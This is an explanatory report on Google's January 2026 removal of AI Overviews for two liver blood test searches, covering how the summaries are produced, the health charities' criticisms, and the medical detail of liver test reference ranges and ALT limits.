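# Google's removal of AI Overviews from some health searches in January 2026

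## What happened in January 2026

In January 2026 Google stopped showing AI-written summaries above its results for two searches about liver blood tests. The change became known nine days after the Guardian, a British newspaper, published an investigation in which health charities and medical experts criticised Google's summaries for some medical searches. Google disputed much of the criticism and declined to discuss the two removed summaries.

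Google calls these summaries AI Overviews. Its Gemini language model generates them from web pages, and Google places them at or near the top of the results page, usually with links.

The Guardian published its first article on Friday 2 January, according to Patient Safety Learning (2026), a British charity that collects news about health care safety. The reporters ran a range of health searches and sent the summaries to charities, medical experts and patient information groups, as Search Engine Journal's *The Guardian: Google AI Overviews Gave Misleading Health Advice* reports. The reviewers objected to advice about diet for people with pancreatic cancer, a test for vaginal cancer, and conditions such as psychosis and eating disorders. Google replied that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots" and that, from what it could assess, the summaries linked to reputable sources and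 told readers to seek expert advice.

The Guardian's second article, which Patient Safety Learning dates to Sunday 11 January, reported that AI Overviews no longer appeared for the query "what is the normal range for liver blood tests", or for the same question with "function" in place of "blood". Both queries seek the reference range, the interval that a laboratory prints as normal, for a group of blood measurements that doctors use to look for and monitor liver disease. The charities complained that the summary gave numbers with so little context that a seriously ill person might believe they were well.

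In *Google removes multiple AI health summaries*, a Google spokesperson told The Independent, "We do not comment on individual removals within Search." The spokesperson said that when summaries miss some context, Google works on "broad improvements" and also acts under its policies "where appropriate". The company's clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that in many instances the information "was not inaccurate". Google did not say which kind of action, if either, led to the change to the liver searches. An employee may have blocked two phrases, or a broader adjustment may have affected them.

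The exact date of the removal is not public, but the summaries were gone by Sunday, 11 January. Edwards (2026), in *Google removes some AI health summaries after investigation finds "dangerous" flaws*, wrote on the technology site Ars Technica that Google removed them that Sunday, the same day the Guardian's second article appeared. Gizmodo (2026), in *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare*, wrote only that the Guardian reported the removal on Sunday. Google may have acted earlier, since the Guardian must have noticed the summaries were missing before it wrote about them. Gizmodo added that on Tuesday morning, 13 January, the two searches still brought up no AI Overview, only short excerpts from ordinary results.

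### The search features involved

Google's systems decide whether to show an AI Overview for each query, meaning the exact words a person types into the search box. Many queries don't trigger one. A summary can therefore disappear for one wording of a question and remain for another, as happened with the liver tests.

In its reply to the Guardian, Google argued that AI Overviews are about as accurate as its other search features, including featured snippets. Featured snippets, which are older, quote a passage word for word from a single web page, whereas an AI Overview is new text that draws on several pages (PPC Land, *Explaining AI Overviews*, 2026). A reader can check a snippet against its source page, but a sentence in an AI Overview may not appear on any page, even when all the pages it draws on are reliable.

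AI Mode is a third product, which people open from its own tab. NHS Knowledge and Library Services, which supports librarians in England's health service, describes it as an optional feature that gives conversational, detailed answers instead of a list of links. PPC Land notes that AI Mode and AI Overviews may use different models and techniques, so the same question can get two different answers. The Guardian's January articles were about AI Overviews. In July 2026, on the *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), told investors that the company had recently combined the two products into one search experience. Kanchwala reported in *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'* that by late October Pichai was describing a merger that also included traditional search.

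Google uses the label "Your Money or Your Life" (YMYL) for topics, including health, on which bad information can do serious damage, and it holds them to a higher quality standard. But when Ahrefs, a company that sells tools for analysing search traffic, examined 146 million results pages, it found an AI Overview on 44.1% of those for medical YMYL queries. Search Engine Journal, which cites the analysis, says this is more than double the rate for all queries in the data.

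### Launch and reach

AI Overviews began as Search Generative Experience, an experiment that Google unveiled in May 2023 and that users had to switch on. In May 2024 Google renamed the feature and launched it in the United States. Within days people were sharing absurd results. The best known was a suggestion to use glue to keep cheese on a pizza, which PPC Land traces to an old forum post. Liz Reid, who ran Google Search, responded on 30 May 2024. She blamed misread queries and topics with little good material on the web, and said content policy violations occurred in fewer than one in every seven million unique queries with a summary. That figure does not measure how often summaries are wrong.

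Google launched AI Overviews in Britain, India, Japan, Brazil, Mexico and Indonesia in August 2024, about seven months before UK health charities first met to compare their experiences of the feature. It was available in more than 100 countries by October 2024 and in 200 countries and territories and 40 languages by May 2025, but it did not reach France until July 2026.

The number of users grew as AI Overviews expanded to more places. Deccan Chronicle's *Google's AI Overviews Hits 2 Billion Users* records a rise from 1.5 billion monthly users in May 2025 to 2 billion at a later announcement. Pichai (2026) gives the latest figures in *I/O 2026*, the text of his speech at Google's annual developer conference. He says that more than 2.5 billion people use AI Overviews each month and more than 1 billion use AI Mode. Fortune (2026) also reported the AI Overviews figure from the event on 19 May.

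These counts come from Google and cover every subject, so they don't directly measure how many people read health summaries. A survey by the polling company Ipsos gives some idea of the British audience. It found that half of people use Google to look for health information, about as many as use the National Health Service (NHS) website. Patient Information Forum's *Google AI Search results & the Health Sector*, which the charities wrote in May 2025, cites the survey and describes several of the errors that the Guardian later reported.

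### The parties

The dispute set Google against the Guardian and a group of British health organisations, which supplied much of the expertise. Google holds more than 90% of the world's search engine market, according to The Independent.

The liver test example came from the British Liver Trust, a charity for people with liver disease. Pamela Healy, its chief executive, and Vanessa Hebditch, its director of communications and policy, both welcomed Google's change but warned that rewording the question could still bring up a misleading summary.

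The Patient Information Forum, directed by Sophie Randall, is a membership body for people who produce health information. It has certified 150 organisations under its quality mark, the PIF TICK. The forum states in *PIF to call for UK-wide framework for safe AI-generated health information* that it worked with the Guardian on the early 2026 articles. The newspaper's evidence and the charities' evidence therefore overlap and are not two separate discoveries. The forum later gathered support for an open letter asking the UK government to lead work on a national framework for AI-generated health information.

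Three more charities supplied examples or comment. Anna Jewell of Pancreatic Cancer UK called the dietary advice "completely incorrect". Athena Lamnisos, chief executive of the gynaecological cancer charity The Eve Appeal, objected to the answer about vaginal cancer. Patient Information Forum's *The Eve Appeal shares concerns over Google AI search summaries* reports that the charity had run that search itself. Stephen Buckley, head of information at the mental health charity Mind, spoke about psychosis and eating disorders. All of these charities also endorsed the 2025 report.

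### Press coverage

British Liver Trust (2026) says the story reached "hundreds of media outlets worldwide" but does not list them. Specialist health publications picked up the first article within days. Health Tech World published *Google's AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026) on 5 January. The technology press covered the removal, including Android Authority in *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026). So did news organisations in South Asia, including Business Standard in India (*Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm*) and ARY News in Pakistan (*Google removes AI Overviews for liver tests following report on misleading data*, 2026).

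Much of this coverage retold the Guardian's findings, so the amount of it does little to show whether they were right. A few outlets added their own reporting. Gizmodo described what the two searches returned on the Tuesday. The Independent and Tom's Guide (in *'We work to make broad improvements'*) obtained nearly identical statements from Google. Some editors were wary of stating the removal as fact. Becker's Hospital Review, an American trade publication, wrote in *Google pulls AI summaries for liver test queries amid accuracy concerns* only that Google "appears to have removed" the summaries, and credited the technology site TechCrunch.

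The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, also recorded the case in its public AI monitor, which sorts news reports into "incidents", where an AI system has done harm, and "hazards", where it might. OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026) classifies the Guardian's findings as an incident and lists physical injury and death among the types of harm. That classification deserves little weight. An AI system wrote the explanation for it, the OECD says the monitor's contents are not its official view, and the entry is based on experts' warnings about what could happen to patients and identifies no one who was harmed.

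### Timeline

The dates for 2025 come mainly from the Patient Information Forum and the British Liver Trust. The dates for court rulings and product changes come mainly from PPC Land.

- March 2025: Seventy health organisations discuss AI Overviews at an online meeting.
- May 2025: The Patient Information Forum and the charities Marie Curie and Macmillan Cancer Support produce a report on the problem.
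- July 2025: Google receives a presentation of the report.
- 10 September 2025: A Frankfurt court accepts that Google could in principle be liable for a false AI Overview.
- 2 January 2026: The Guardian publishes its first article.
- 11 January 2026: The Guardian reports that summaries have gone from two liver test queries.
- 29 January 2026: The British Liver Trust publishes a statement welcoming Google's changes.
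- February 2026: The Guardian publishes Gregory's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*.
- May 2026: Researchers release *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), a study of the summaries and their sources.
- 28 May 2026: A Munich court holds Google directly liable for defamatory text in an AI Overview.
- June 2026: Google tests a setting that lets website owners keep their pages out of AI Overviews.
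- 22 July 2026: Google launches AI Overviews in France.
- 17 August 2026: McPhee (2026), in *Charity websites hit by rollout of Google AI answers*, reports that health charities are losing web traffic.
- 20 October 2026: Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Overviews Label Missing On Some AI Overviews*, reports that some summaries on desktop computers lack their label.
- 2 November 2026: Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, reports on a study that found one claim in nine without support in its sources.

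## How Google produces an AI Overview

To produce an AI Overview, Google's systems interpret the query, decide whether a summary should appear, run related searches and retrieve pages. A Gemini model then writes the text, which appears with links. Google describes this process in help pages, blog posts and guides for website owners, but it doesn't publish the thresholds its systems apply or the instructions the model receives. Researchers try to infer these by submitting thousands of queries and studying the results. Google's patent *Generative summaries for search results* describes in more technical detail how the product might work, but companies often patent designs they never use.

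Errors in a health answer can arise at any of these steps, and fixing one step may not correct an error from another.

### Deciding whether to show a summary

Google's systems first have to work out what the person wants. The patent describes software that can add to a query or rewrite it using the person's location, profile and recent searches. Health questions often leave out the facts that matter most, such as age, sex or country, and a wrong guess at this stage affects the rest of the process. In a blog post titled *AI Overviews*, Google blamed misread queries for some of the absurd answers of May 2024.

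Google next decides whether a search should trigger a summary. *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) gives two conditions: the summary should add something to the ordinary results, and Google's systems should have "high confidence in the quality of the responses". Google also tries to avoid summaries on highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics, and on "data voids", which are subjects with little good material on the web.

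Robby Stein, Google's vice president of product for Search, told CNN that the system tries summaries on a type of question, checks whether people engage with them, and applies the result to similar queries, according to Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews are tested and removed based on engagement*. This is a weak safeguard for medical questions, because a reader who believes a wrong answer may engage with it as much as with a right one. Engineers also have a part in the decision, according to Google's 2025 job advertisement *Senior Software Engineer, Search, AI Answers Quality*.

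Outsiders can see which searches produce an AI Overview, but not how Google decides. *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, a paper by researchers at Washington University in St. Louis, found summaries far more often on questions than on other queries, and more often on health than on politics. The paper attributes the differences between topics to editorial choices that Google hasn't disclosed, but its data can't confirm that explanation. A topic may get few summaries because Google restricts it, or because searches on it rarely call for an explanation.

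Any summary is a risk for some queries, such as "I'm being spied on", which a person experiencing psychosis might search. Mind found that Google showed one for this query. According to the Patient Information Forum, the summary treated the spying as real and discussed how to identify the spy. *An overview of SGE* (Venkatachary, 2023), Google's account of the experiment that became AI Overviews, states that the system should produce no summary for queries that suggest a vulnerable person. Its example is self-harm, for which Google shows a hotline. The danger is much harder to detect in a query about spies because it contains no medical word.

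### Finding the pages

Google often searches for more than the person typed. A model generates several related queries and the system runs them at the same time, a technique Google calls query fan-out. Google's example, in its guide for website owners, is a question about how to fix a lawn full of weeds, which might set off searches for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals and ways to prevent them. Search Engine Journal reports that Nikola Todorovic, a director at Google Search, described the same process on a company podcast. Google writes only that AI Overviews "may" use fan-out, so a short question about liver tests could have led to one search or to several.

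The system then uses Google's ordinary ranking systems to retrieve pages from its index of the web. A language model writes the answer with the help of these pages, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Google's *AI features and your website* says that a page need only be in the index and eligible to appear in ordinary results with a snippet to meet the technical requirements for inclusion. Google doesn't explain how it judges the reliability of sources under its stricter standard for health topics.

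The pages a summary cites often differ from those in the list below it. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* found that nearly 30% of the domains cited in summaries were missing from the first page of results. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 medical questions to Google for *Does the Citation Matter?* and found that the summaries cited only 44.4% of the top five ordinary results. The Washington University researchers infer that Google selects sources for summaries by a separate mechanism. Fan-out could also explain much of the gap, since a page may rank highly for a related search that the reader never sees. Google's FastSearch system may be another reason. According to Tech Policy Press, a US antitrust ruling discusses Google's use of FastSearch to supply Gemini with web results and suggests that a smaller set of websites may be enough for this purpose.

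Retrieval can bring in a page that is accurate for a country other than the searcher's. The Migraine Trust found that summaries about migraine treatment listed medicines that British patients can't get and used American brand names. The liver test summary had a similar problem, as it drew on three American sources and one Indian source. A question about treatment or test results rarely names a country, so Google has to supply that context itself.

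Ranking can also favour a copy over the original. The health company Bupa found a summary that cited a dental website that had copied one of Bupa's articles. The wording was the same, so readers lost nothing at first, but any later correction by Bupa would not appear in the copy.

The pool of pages that AI Overviews can draw on has become less stable since Google began testing an opt-out for website owners. According to Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, sites that opt out no longer appear in AI answers or help to ground them. If many reliable health publishers opted out, the model would have to draw on the remaining sites.

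### Writing the text

A customised version of Gemini, Google's language model, writes the summary. It works alongside Google's search ranking systems and the Knowledge Graph, its store of facts about people, places and things. Google says it built AI Overviews to show only information that top web results back up. It says they therefore "generally don't 'hallucinate'", or invent things, the way other products based on language models might.

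Google accepts that the model can misread a page. In 2023, Venkatachary listed this among SGE's known limitations, describing cases in which it had found suitable sources but "slight misinterpretations of language" changed the meaning. He also reported that human-sounding responses were more likely to contain errors, and that human evaluators trusted these responses more and caught fewer of their errors, so Google limited the system's conversational style.

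A true statement can also mislead if it leaves out a qualification, such as how weak the trials of a treatment were. The Migraine Trust objected to a summary that mentioned trials of ginger and seemed to recommend it as a treatment. The charity said the trials were small, old and unreliable, and that there has never been enough evidence to recommend ginger.

DEJAN, a search consultancy, infers from its study of Gemini's web searches that Google splits each page into sentences and passes the model only those that seem relevant to the query. If so, a warning further down the page might never reach the model. This is an outside reconstruction of how Gemini uses the web in general, so it doesn't establish what happened in any particular AI Overview.

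The model can also make mistakes when it combines facts. The MS Society found a summary that treated primary progressive and secondary progressive multiple sclerosis as successive stages, although they are different diagnoses with different treatments. The charity suspected that the names had caused the error, since "secondary" usually comes after "primary".

### Attaching the links

Google describes the links as pages that support the summary. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of AI shopping recommendations, found some links inside the text and a longer list in a separate panel. On average, the panel linked to about seven pages and the text to about six, all of which were also in the panel. A page listed only in the panel isn't visibly attached to any sentence, so readers can't tell which part of the summary it is meant to support.

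A link beside a sentence may not support it. In one search by Agnoli and colleagues, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The summary included advice to keep the child awake, but none of the pages it cited included that advice. The Lullaby Trust, a British charity that works on safe sleep for babies, found a claim in a summary that the charity had collaborated with Purflo on a baby bed. It had never worked with the company, whose products conflict with the charity's safety advice, and it couldn't find the claim anywhere else online.

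Agnoli and colleagues found that 327 of 3,481 summaries (9.4%) had no links. These were most common for questions that the researchers classed as high risk. All the questions came from a test for chatbots and were longer than typical searches. Among the shorter questions, 5.8% of summaries had no links.

### Why the same query gets different answers

According to the Patient Information Forum, The Eve Appeal got a different response, with information from different sources, each time it repeated its search about vaginal cancer. The charities' 2025 report described getting the same answer twice as "virtually impossible", even with identical wording.

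*Measuring Google AI Overviews* supports the complaint. It compared repeated searches for the same query and found that Google made the same decision about whether to show a summary in 95.92% of pairs, but only 0.06% of pairs had identical text and only 0.24% had the same links. These figures overstate the problem for health searches, because the queries were trending topics, some of which recurred over several days as the news changed. Two summaries can also give the same advice in different words.

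The researchers used a fresh browser with no stored data for every search, so personal history can't explain that variation. One cause is that language models usually choose their words partly at random. The related searches that a model generates probably vary in the same way, and a different search can bring back different pages. The web also changes from day to day, as do Google's models and settings.

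Ordinary users may see further differences because Google personalises some summaries, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Personalizing Some AI Overviews & AI Mode Answers*. Search Engine Journal reports that Stein called this a "smaller adjustment" because Google wants results to be consistent between people.

This variation makes errors hard to verify. In May 2024, when fake screenshots of AI Overviews were circulating, Google encouraged people to check them by running the searches themselves. But getting a different answer on a later search doesn't prove that a screenshot is fake or that Google has fixed an error. Google warns on its help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* that the summaries "can and will make mistakes" and advises people to ask several versions of a question. A patient who does this may get several different answers and have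 no way to choose between them.

### Whether the links show where the text came from

A page can support a sentence without being the reason the model wrote it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls a citation correct if the page supports the statement, and faithful if the statement depended on that page. If a model produces an answer from its training and then cites a page that happens to contain the same answer, the citation is "post-rationalised", even if the page is accurate.

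Google's descriptions allow for two kinds of citation, to pages the system wrote from and to pages it found to support the text. Its guide for website owners says that the system retrieves pages, reviews their information and then generates a response. *AI features and your website* says that the models identify further supporting pages while generating the response. Venkatachary wrote that Google had trained SGE to find results "that corroborate the information presented in the output", which suggests that the system wrote at least some of the text before searching for support. The patent also describes a step in which the system checks whether a document verifies part of the summary and, if so, adds a link there. One system could write from some pages and then look for others that agree.

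Agnoli and colleagues found reason to doubt that the linked pages determine what the text says. Summaries whose statements matched their sources were no more accurate than the rest, and those without links scored about as well as those with them. The researchers suggest that Gemini may rely mostly on its training, or may write first and find links afterwards. A third possibility is that it does use the pages, but they are out of date or disagree with medical consensus. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. Doing so would require comparing the summaries with Gemini's answers to the same questions without retrieval.

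Experiments on other systems show that post-rationalised citations can survive training that rewards correct answers, whether or not the cited passage produced them. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) compared AI search agents trained this way with the models they started from. For two of the agents, Search-R1 and ReSearch, the rate of post-rationalised citations changed by −1.6 to +4.3 percentage points across four datasets, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Google's training may differ, as the company says that for AI Mode it also rewards statements that the model's inputs support. But a post-rationalised citation can also meet that standard, because the cited page agrees with the text.

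The source of an error matters most when someone wants it corrected. If it came from a web page, the publisher can fix the page or Google can stop retrieving it. If it came from Gemini's training, the same sentence may reappear with a different link, and Google would have to change the model, catch the error before displaying it, or stop showing the summary.

Publishing new pages may help. The MS Society published a web page that answered the specific question, and the summary was later correct, though this is only one case and the answer might have changed anyway. The Lullaby Trust couldn't seek a correction to an existing page because it had found none to correct. Publishers can opt out, but PPC Land notes that Google's new setting doesn't stop the company from training models on a site's content. A publisher that opts out could therefore still find the substance of its pages in a summary,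 without a link.

### Health queries and the errors of May 2024

In their 2025 report, the charities say that Google originally planned to exclude health searches from AI Overviews, and ask why it reversed the decision. They give no source, and Google's published plans do not support the claim. When Google announced SGE in May 2023, Venkatachary described a disclaimer for "health-related queries where we do show a response". Google planned to give health answers stronger support from reliable sources. Its outright exclusions covered data voids, explicit or dangerous topics, and searches that showed signs of a vulnerable person. Search Engine Roundtable, a search news site, reported the same plan at the time.

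The belief was common, however, and had some basis. In a post that month, reproduced in iPullRank's *The SEO Weekly*, search consultant Glenn Gabe wrote that many people had expected SGE to avoid medical topics, but that he had just seen it answer a question about strep throat. Search Engine Land's *Test driving Google's Search Generative Experience* found that SGE often declined to answer medical and financial queries. The charities may have mistaken these refusals for a ban. They may also have known of an earlier internal plan, but they don't cite one.

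In its blog post, Google traced the best-known absurd answers of May 2024 to poor sources, such as the forum post behind the advice to put glue on pizza. Hardly anyone had ever searched "How many rocks should I eat?", and few serious pages discussed the question. A geological software company had republished a satirical article about it on its website. The AI Overview linked to that page and matched its content, so checking the answer against its source would not have revealed a mistake. Google said that in a small number of other cases, the system had misinterpreted the language on a page.

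Google also said that some of the most alarming screenshots were fakes, including ones about depression and smoking in pregnancy. It made more than a dozen technical changes, which included detecting nonsensical queries better, limiting the use of satire and user-written content, and restricting summaries for queries where they had proved less helpful. It aimed to show no summaries for serious news. For health, it announced only "additional triggering refinements", meaning changes to when summaries appear, and didn't name the queries or conditions they covered.

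Summaries became much rarer around this time. The Tom's Guide article *It looks like Google is backpedalling on AI Overviews in Search results* cites figures from BrightEdge, a search marketing company, showing that the share of queries with a summary fell from 27% at launch to 11%. The figures cover all subjects, so they don't show how much Google cut back on health.

Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Showing More Health Related AI Overviews* documented that health summaries later became more common again, but that some more serious health queries still produced none. In 2025 Google announced that it would extend the feature's health coverage further, according to BGR's *AI Overviews Will Show Even More Health Info In Google Search*.

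## The answer about normal liver blood test results

The British Liver Trust came across the disputed answer in early 2025, when it searched Google for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests". People tend to ask this when they already have a result. GPs in Britain often order the tests. According to Patient Information Forum's 2025 report, patients often receive the figures with no explanation, so they look for one online.

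### What Google showed

The AI Overview was mostly a list of tests and numbers. According to The Independent, Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust told the Guardian that the tests appeared in bold, which made it "very easy for readers to miss" that the numbers might not be the right ones for their test. She also said the summary gave no warning that a person with serious liver disease can have normal results. *AI-generated health summaries removed*, an article from the British diabetes charity DRWF, adds that the answer did not account for a patient's nationality, sex, ethnicity or age.

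The British Liver Trust tells patients that the answer looked useful for everyone but was "only definitely correct" for men tested at one American hospital. The charity doesn't name the hospital, but Mayo Clinic's *Liver function tests* fits the description. It lists nine measurements, starting with a range of 7 to 55 for the enzyme ALT, and then states that the results are typical for adult men and may differ between laboratories.

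*All About Liver Function Tests*, from the Indian chain Apollo Hospitals, has a table with the same figures as Mayo's for all nine measurements, but no note beside it about adult men. Neither hospital is confirmed as a source of Google's answer, which cited three American pages and one Indian one. But the match suggests that several links under a summary may lead back to a single set of figures, and that a caveat can be lost before Google's model processes the page.

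Google regenerates its summaries, so the wording in early 2025 probably differed from what the Guardian saw in January 2026, but the complaints were nearly the same both times.

### What the tests measure

The name "liver function test" is misleading because most abnormal results are for enzymes, which leak into the blood when cells are damaged and show little about how well the liver works. Newsome, Cramb and colleagues (2017) therefore prefer the term "liver blood tests" in *Guidelines on the management of abnormal liver blood tests*, written for the British Society of Gastroenterology. The table combines their account of the six main measurements with ranges from Mayo Clinic. Enzyme results are in units per litre (U/L).

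| Measurement | Mayo's range | What it is | What an abnormal result can indicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALT (alanine aminotransferase) | 7–55 U/L | An enzyme found mainly in liver cells | High: injury to liver cells |
| AST (aspartate aminotransferase) | 8–48 U/L | An enzyme found in the liver, heart and muscles | High: liver injury, but also a heart attack or muscle inflammation |
| ALP (alkaline phosphatase) | 40–129 U/L | An enzyme from the bile ducts and bone | High: blocked or diseased bile ducts, bone disease, vitamin D deficiency |
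| GGT (gamma-glutamyltransferase) | 8–61 U/L | An enzyme found in the liver and several other organs, but not in bone | High: obesity, heavy drinking, the effect of some drugs |
| Bilirubin | 0.1–1.2 mg/dL | A waste product of old red blood cells, which the liver clears | High: liver disease, blocked bile ducts, or Gilbert's syndrome, which is harmless |
| Albumin | 3.5–5.0 g/dL | A protein that only the liver makes | Low: a failing liver, but also sepsis, kidney disease or poor absorption of food |

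Doctors read these results together. For example, a high ALP alone could come from bone or the liver, but a high GGT alongside it points to the liver. A list of separate ranges for each test leaves this out.

### How laboratories set a normal range

To set a reference range, a laboratory or research team tests a large number of people it considers healthy and cuts off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of results. The remaining 95% becomes the normal range, so one healthy person in twenty falls outside it by design. The procedure does not test whether the people inside the range have healthy livers.

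The upper limit of a normal result depends heavily on which people count as "healthy". *Updated Reference Limits for Liver Blood Tests* (Åberg, Jula and colleagues, 2025) started with 5,412 Finnish adults. In the whole sample, the upper limit for ALT was 84 for men and 50 for women. The researchers then excluded heavy drinkers and people with signs of fatty liver or liver scarring, diabetes, excess weight, or other illnesses or medicines that might affect the results. In the remaining 396 people, the limits fell to 57 for men and 35 for women.

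Even then, the limit depended on the statistical method. A second method gave 47 for men and 31 for women in the same healthy group. That group included only 137 men with ALT results, so three or four men determined where the top 2.5% began.

Sex matters for ALT in all of these versions, but age or pregnancy can matter more for other measurements. Growing bones raise ALP in children. In pregnancy, the placenta raises ALP, and albumin often falls. Laboratories also use different equipment and chemicals, and many don't set their own limits. *Determining Upper Limit of Alanine Aminotransferase in Iranian Cohort Population* notes that laboratories still use test manufacturers' limits, sometimes with one figure for both sexes.

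Specialists disagree about whether the usual ALT limits are too high. *Normal Limit for Serum Alanine Aminotransferase Level and Distribution of Metabolic Factors* traces the common limit of 40 to the 1950s and says that the people whose results were used to set it probably included many with undetected fatty liver disease. Newsome and colleagues share the concern. The Finnish results complicate this concern, because the limit for men was still 57 after the researchers had removed everyone with signs of fatty liver. It would have been 41 if they had cut off the top 5% instead of the top 2.5%. The dispute is partly about how many healthy people doctors are willing to alarm to detect more disease.

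International guidelines don't settle what counts as normal. *Revisiting the Gray Zone in HBeAg-Negative Chronic Hepatitis B* compares the limits favoured by the American (AASLD), Asian Pacific (APASL) and European (EASL) liver associations. Medical reference works and hospitals publish more figures, including those in Merck Manuals' *Laboratory Tests of the Liver and Gallbladder* and Cleveland Clinic's *Liver Tests*. In Britain, Harman, Ryder and colleagues (2015) give their local laboratory's limits in *Direct targeting of risk factors significantly increases the detection of liver cirrhosis*, a study in Nottingham.

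| Source of the ALT limit | Men (U/L) | Women (U/L) |
|---|---|---|
| AASLD | 35 | 25 |
| APASL | 40 | 40 |
| EASL | close to 40 | close to 40 |
| Hepatitis B treatment guidelines, cited by Newsome and colleagues | 30 | 19 |
| Merck Manuals | 29–33 | 19–25 |
| Cleveland Clinic | 40 | 19 |
| Nottingham laboratory, in Harman and colleagues | 45 | 35 |
| Healthiest Finnish group, in Åberg and colleagues | 57 | 35 |
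| Mayo Clinic | 55 | no separate figure |

A woman's ALT of 38 is well within Mayo's normal range and just within the Asian Pacific limit. The same result would be slightly high in Nottingham and twice the limit at the Cleveland Clinic. A reader who sees only one of these figures can't tell that some describe a healthy population while others help doctors decide whom to investigate or treat.

### Healthy people outside the range

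A panel of several tests produces more false alarms than a single test. If each test's normal range covers 95% of healthy people and the results are independent, the chance that a healthy person is inside all six ranges is 0.95^6, or 73.5%. The other 26% would have at least one result outside its range. With all nine measurements on Mayo's list, that figure would rise to 37%.

The true share is lower because liver tests aren't independent. ALT and AST, for instance, tend to rise together, so the same people are often outside both ranges. Half of the 26% also comes from results on the harmless side of the range, such as a low ALT. If only high enzymes, high bilirubin and low albumin count as worrying, each test gives a worrying result for 2.5% of healthy people, and six independent tests give at least one for 14%.

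Abnormal results are common in practice. Newsome and colleagues report that general practices sent one Birmingham hospital trust 130,849 requests for liver blood tests in 2016, and that 30% came back with at least one abnormal result. That figure can't be used to check the calculation, because these patients' doctors had some reason to test them. According to the guideline, adding GGT to the panel raises an adult's chance of an abnormal result from about 15% to 30%.

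### Ill people inside the range

A normal result in someone with serious liver disease is the more dangerous error, and it was the charity's main concern. *Embedding assessment of liver fibrosis into routine diabetic review in primary care*, a British study that used scans to look for liver scarring in people with diabetes, measured how often this happens with ALT. With an upper limit of 40, ALT was high in 54.5% of those with advanced disease (the test's sensitivity), so about 45 in every 100 would have a normal result. Mayo's limit of 55 would miss at least as many, because anyone below 40 is also below 55.

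The study was small, and its percentages are consistent with only 22 people having advanced disease. But another study found something similar. Harman and colleagues offered tests to people at two general practices who drank heavily, had type 2 diabetes or had a persistently high ALT. Scans showed that 98 people had stiff livers, a sign of scarring, and 71 of them (72%) had normal liver enzymes. That figure may be too high for patients in general. Stiffness is an indirect measure of disease, and one criterion for a scan was a high AST compared with ALT, which may have favoured people with low ALT.

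Lower limits detect more people with liver disease but also flag more people without it. When the diabetes researchers reduced the ALT limit to 30 for men and 20 for women, sensitivity rose to 70.0%, but the share of people without advanced disease who had a normal result fell from 90.2% to 69.1%. Whatever the limit, some people with liver disease will have a normal result. *Clinical and histopathological features of chronic hepatitis B* reported significant inflammation or scarring in 129 of 202 biopsied patients whose ALT was below 30 (men) or 19 (women). Patients who have a biopsy aren't typical of everyone with hepatitis B, so the proportion in the wider population may be lower.

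ALT misses these cases because it reflects how many liver cells are being injured now, while scarring builds up over years. According to *Quality Standards for the Management of NAFLD*, from two British liver societies, ALT typically falls as scarring gets worse, and people with cirrhosis, the most severe stage, often have a normal level. Newsome and colleagues contrast a patient who takes a statin and is well despite an ALT of 80 with one who has an ALT of 30 but may die of alcohol-related liver disease within weeks.

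A normal result is still useful. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of 1,000 people with diabetes have advanced liver disease. Based on the diabetes study's results for a limit of 40, about 23 of the 50 would have a normal ALT, as would 857 of the other 950. A normal result would therefore roughly halve a person's estimated chance of having advanced disease, from 5% to 2.6% (23 out of 880).

For the general population, the outlook after a normal test is better still. Åberg and colleagues followed 20,423 Finns with no known liver disease. About 100 later developed cirrhosis, liver cancer or another serious liver condition, and 68 of them had a normal ALT at the start. Yet a person with a normal ALT had only a 0.3% chance of such an illness within ten years. Most cases came from the normal group because nearly everyone was in it. Google's list would therefore have correctly reassured most readers,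 but it was a danger to those who drank heavily, had diabetes or had a doctor who already suspected liver disease.

British doctors now have a better way to use the same blood tests. New national guidelines, which the British Liver Trust describes under its current name in Liver UK's *New liver disease guidelines* (2026), recommend starting with a score called FIB-4. A second blood test or a scan follows where needed. For the first time, the guidelines also recommend assessing people with type 2 diabetes for advanced liver disease, even if they feel well. The formula for the score is:

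FIB-4 = (age × AST) ÷ (platelet count × √ALT)

Platelets are blood cells that help with clotting, and their number tends to fall in advanced liver disease. A 68-year-old with an AST of 42, an ALT of 28 and a platelet count of 155 has three results within ordinary limits, and would have found nothing wrong by comparing each number with Google's list. Their FIB-4 score, however, is 2,856 ÷ 820, or about 3.5, which is above the threshold of 3.25 that Harman and colleagues used to identify likely scarring. FIB-4 also misses many cases. In the Nottingham study, only 10.2% of people with stiff livers scored above that threshold.

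### How the charity's claims hold up

The British Liver Trust made several factual claims about the answer in the 2025 report, including that it was accurate only for adult men. This is well supported for ALT, where the Finnish limit for men was more than 60% higher than the limit for women. The bilirubin limits were much closer, at 28 micromoles per litre for men and 25 for women. The claim also overstates the answer's accuracy for men, because Mayo's ALT limit of 55 would be wrong for a man whose sample went to the Nottingham laboratory, where the limit was 45.

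The charity said that ranges also vary widely with age and ethnicity. ALP in children is a clear example of variation with age. There is less support for variation with ethnicity. Global Liver Institute's *Know your Liver Labs* (2026), a leaflet from an American patient group, lists ethnicity as one reason ranges differ, but Health New Zealand's *Understanding your liver function results* lists only sex, age, pregnancy and other health conditions.

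Clinical literature can't confirm that three of the sources were American and one Indian, since that depends on the links the charity saw. A source's country is a weak guide to whether its figures suit a British patient, though it matters more for units of measurement. Mayo and the Cleveland Clinic are both American, but their ALT limits for a woman differ by a factor of almost three.

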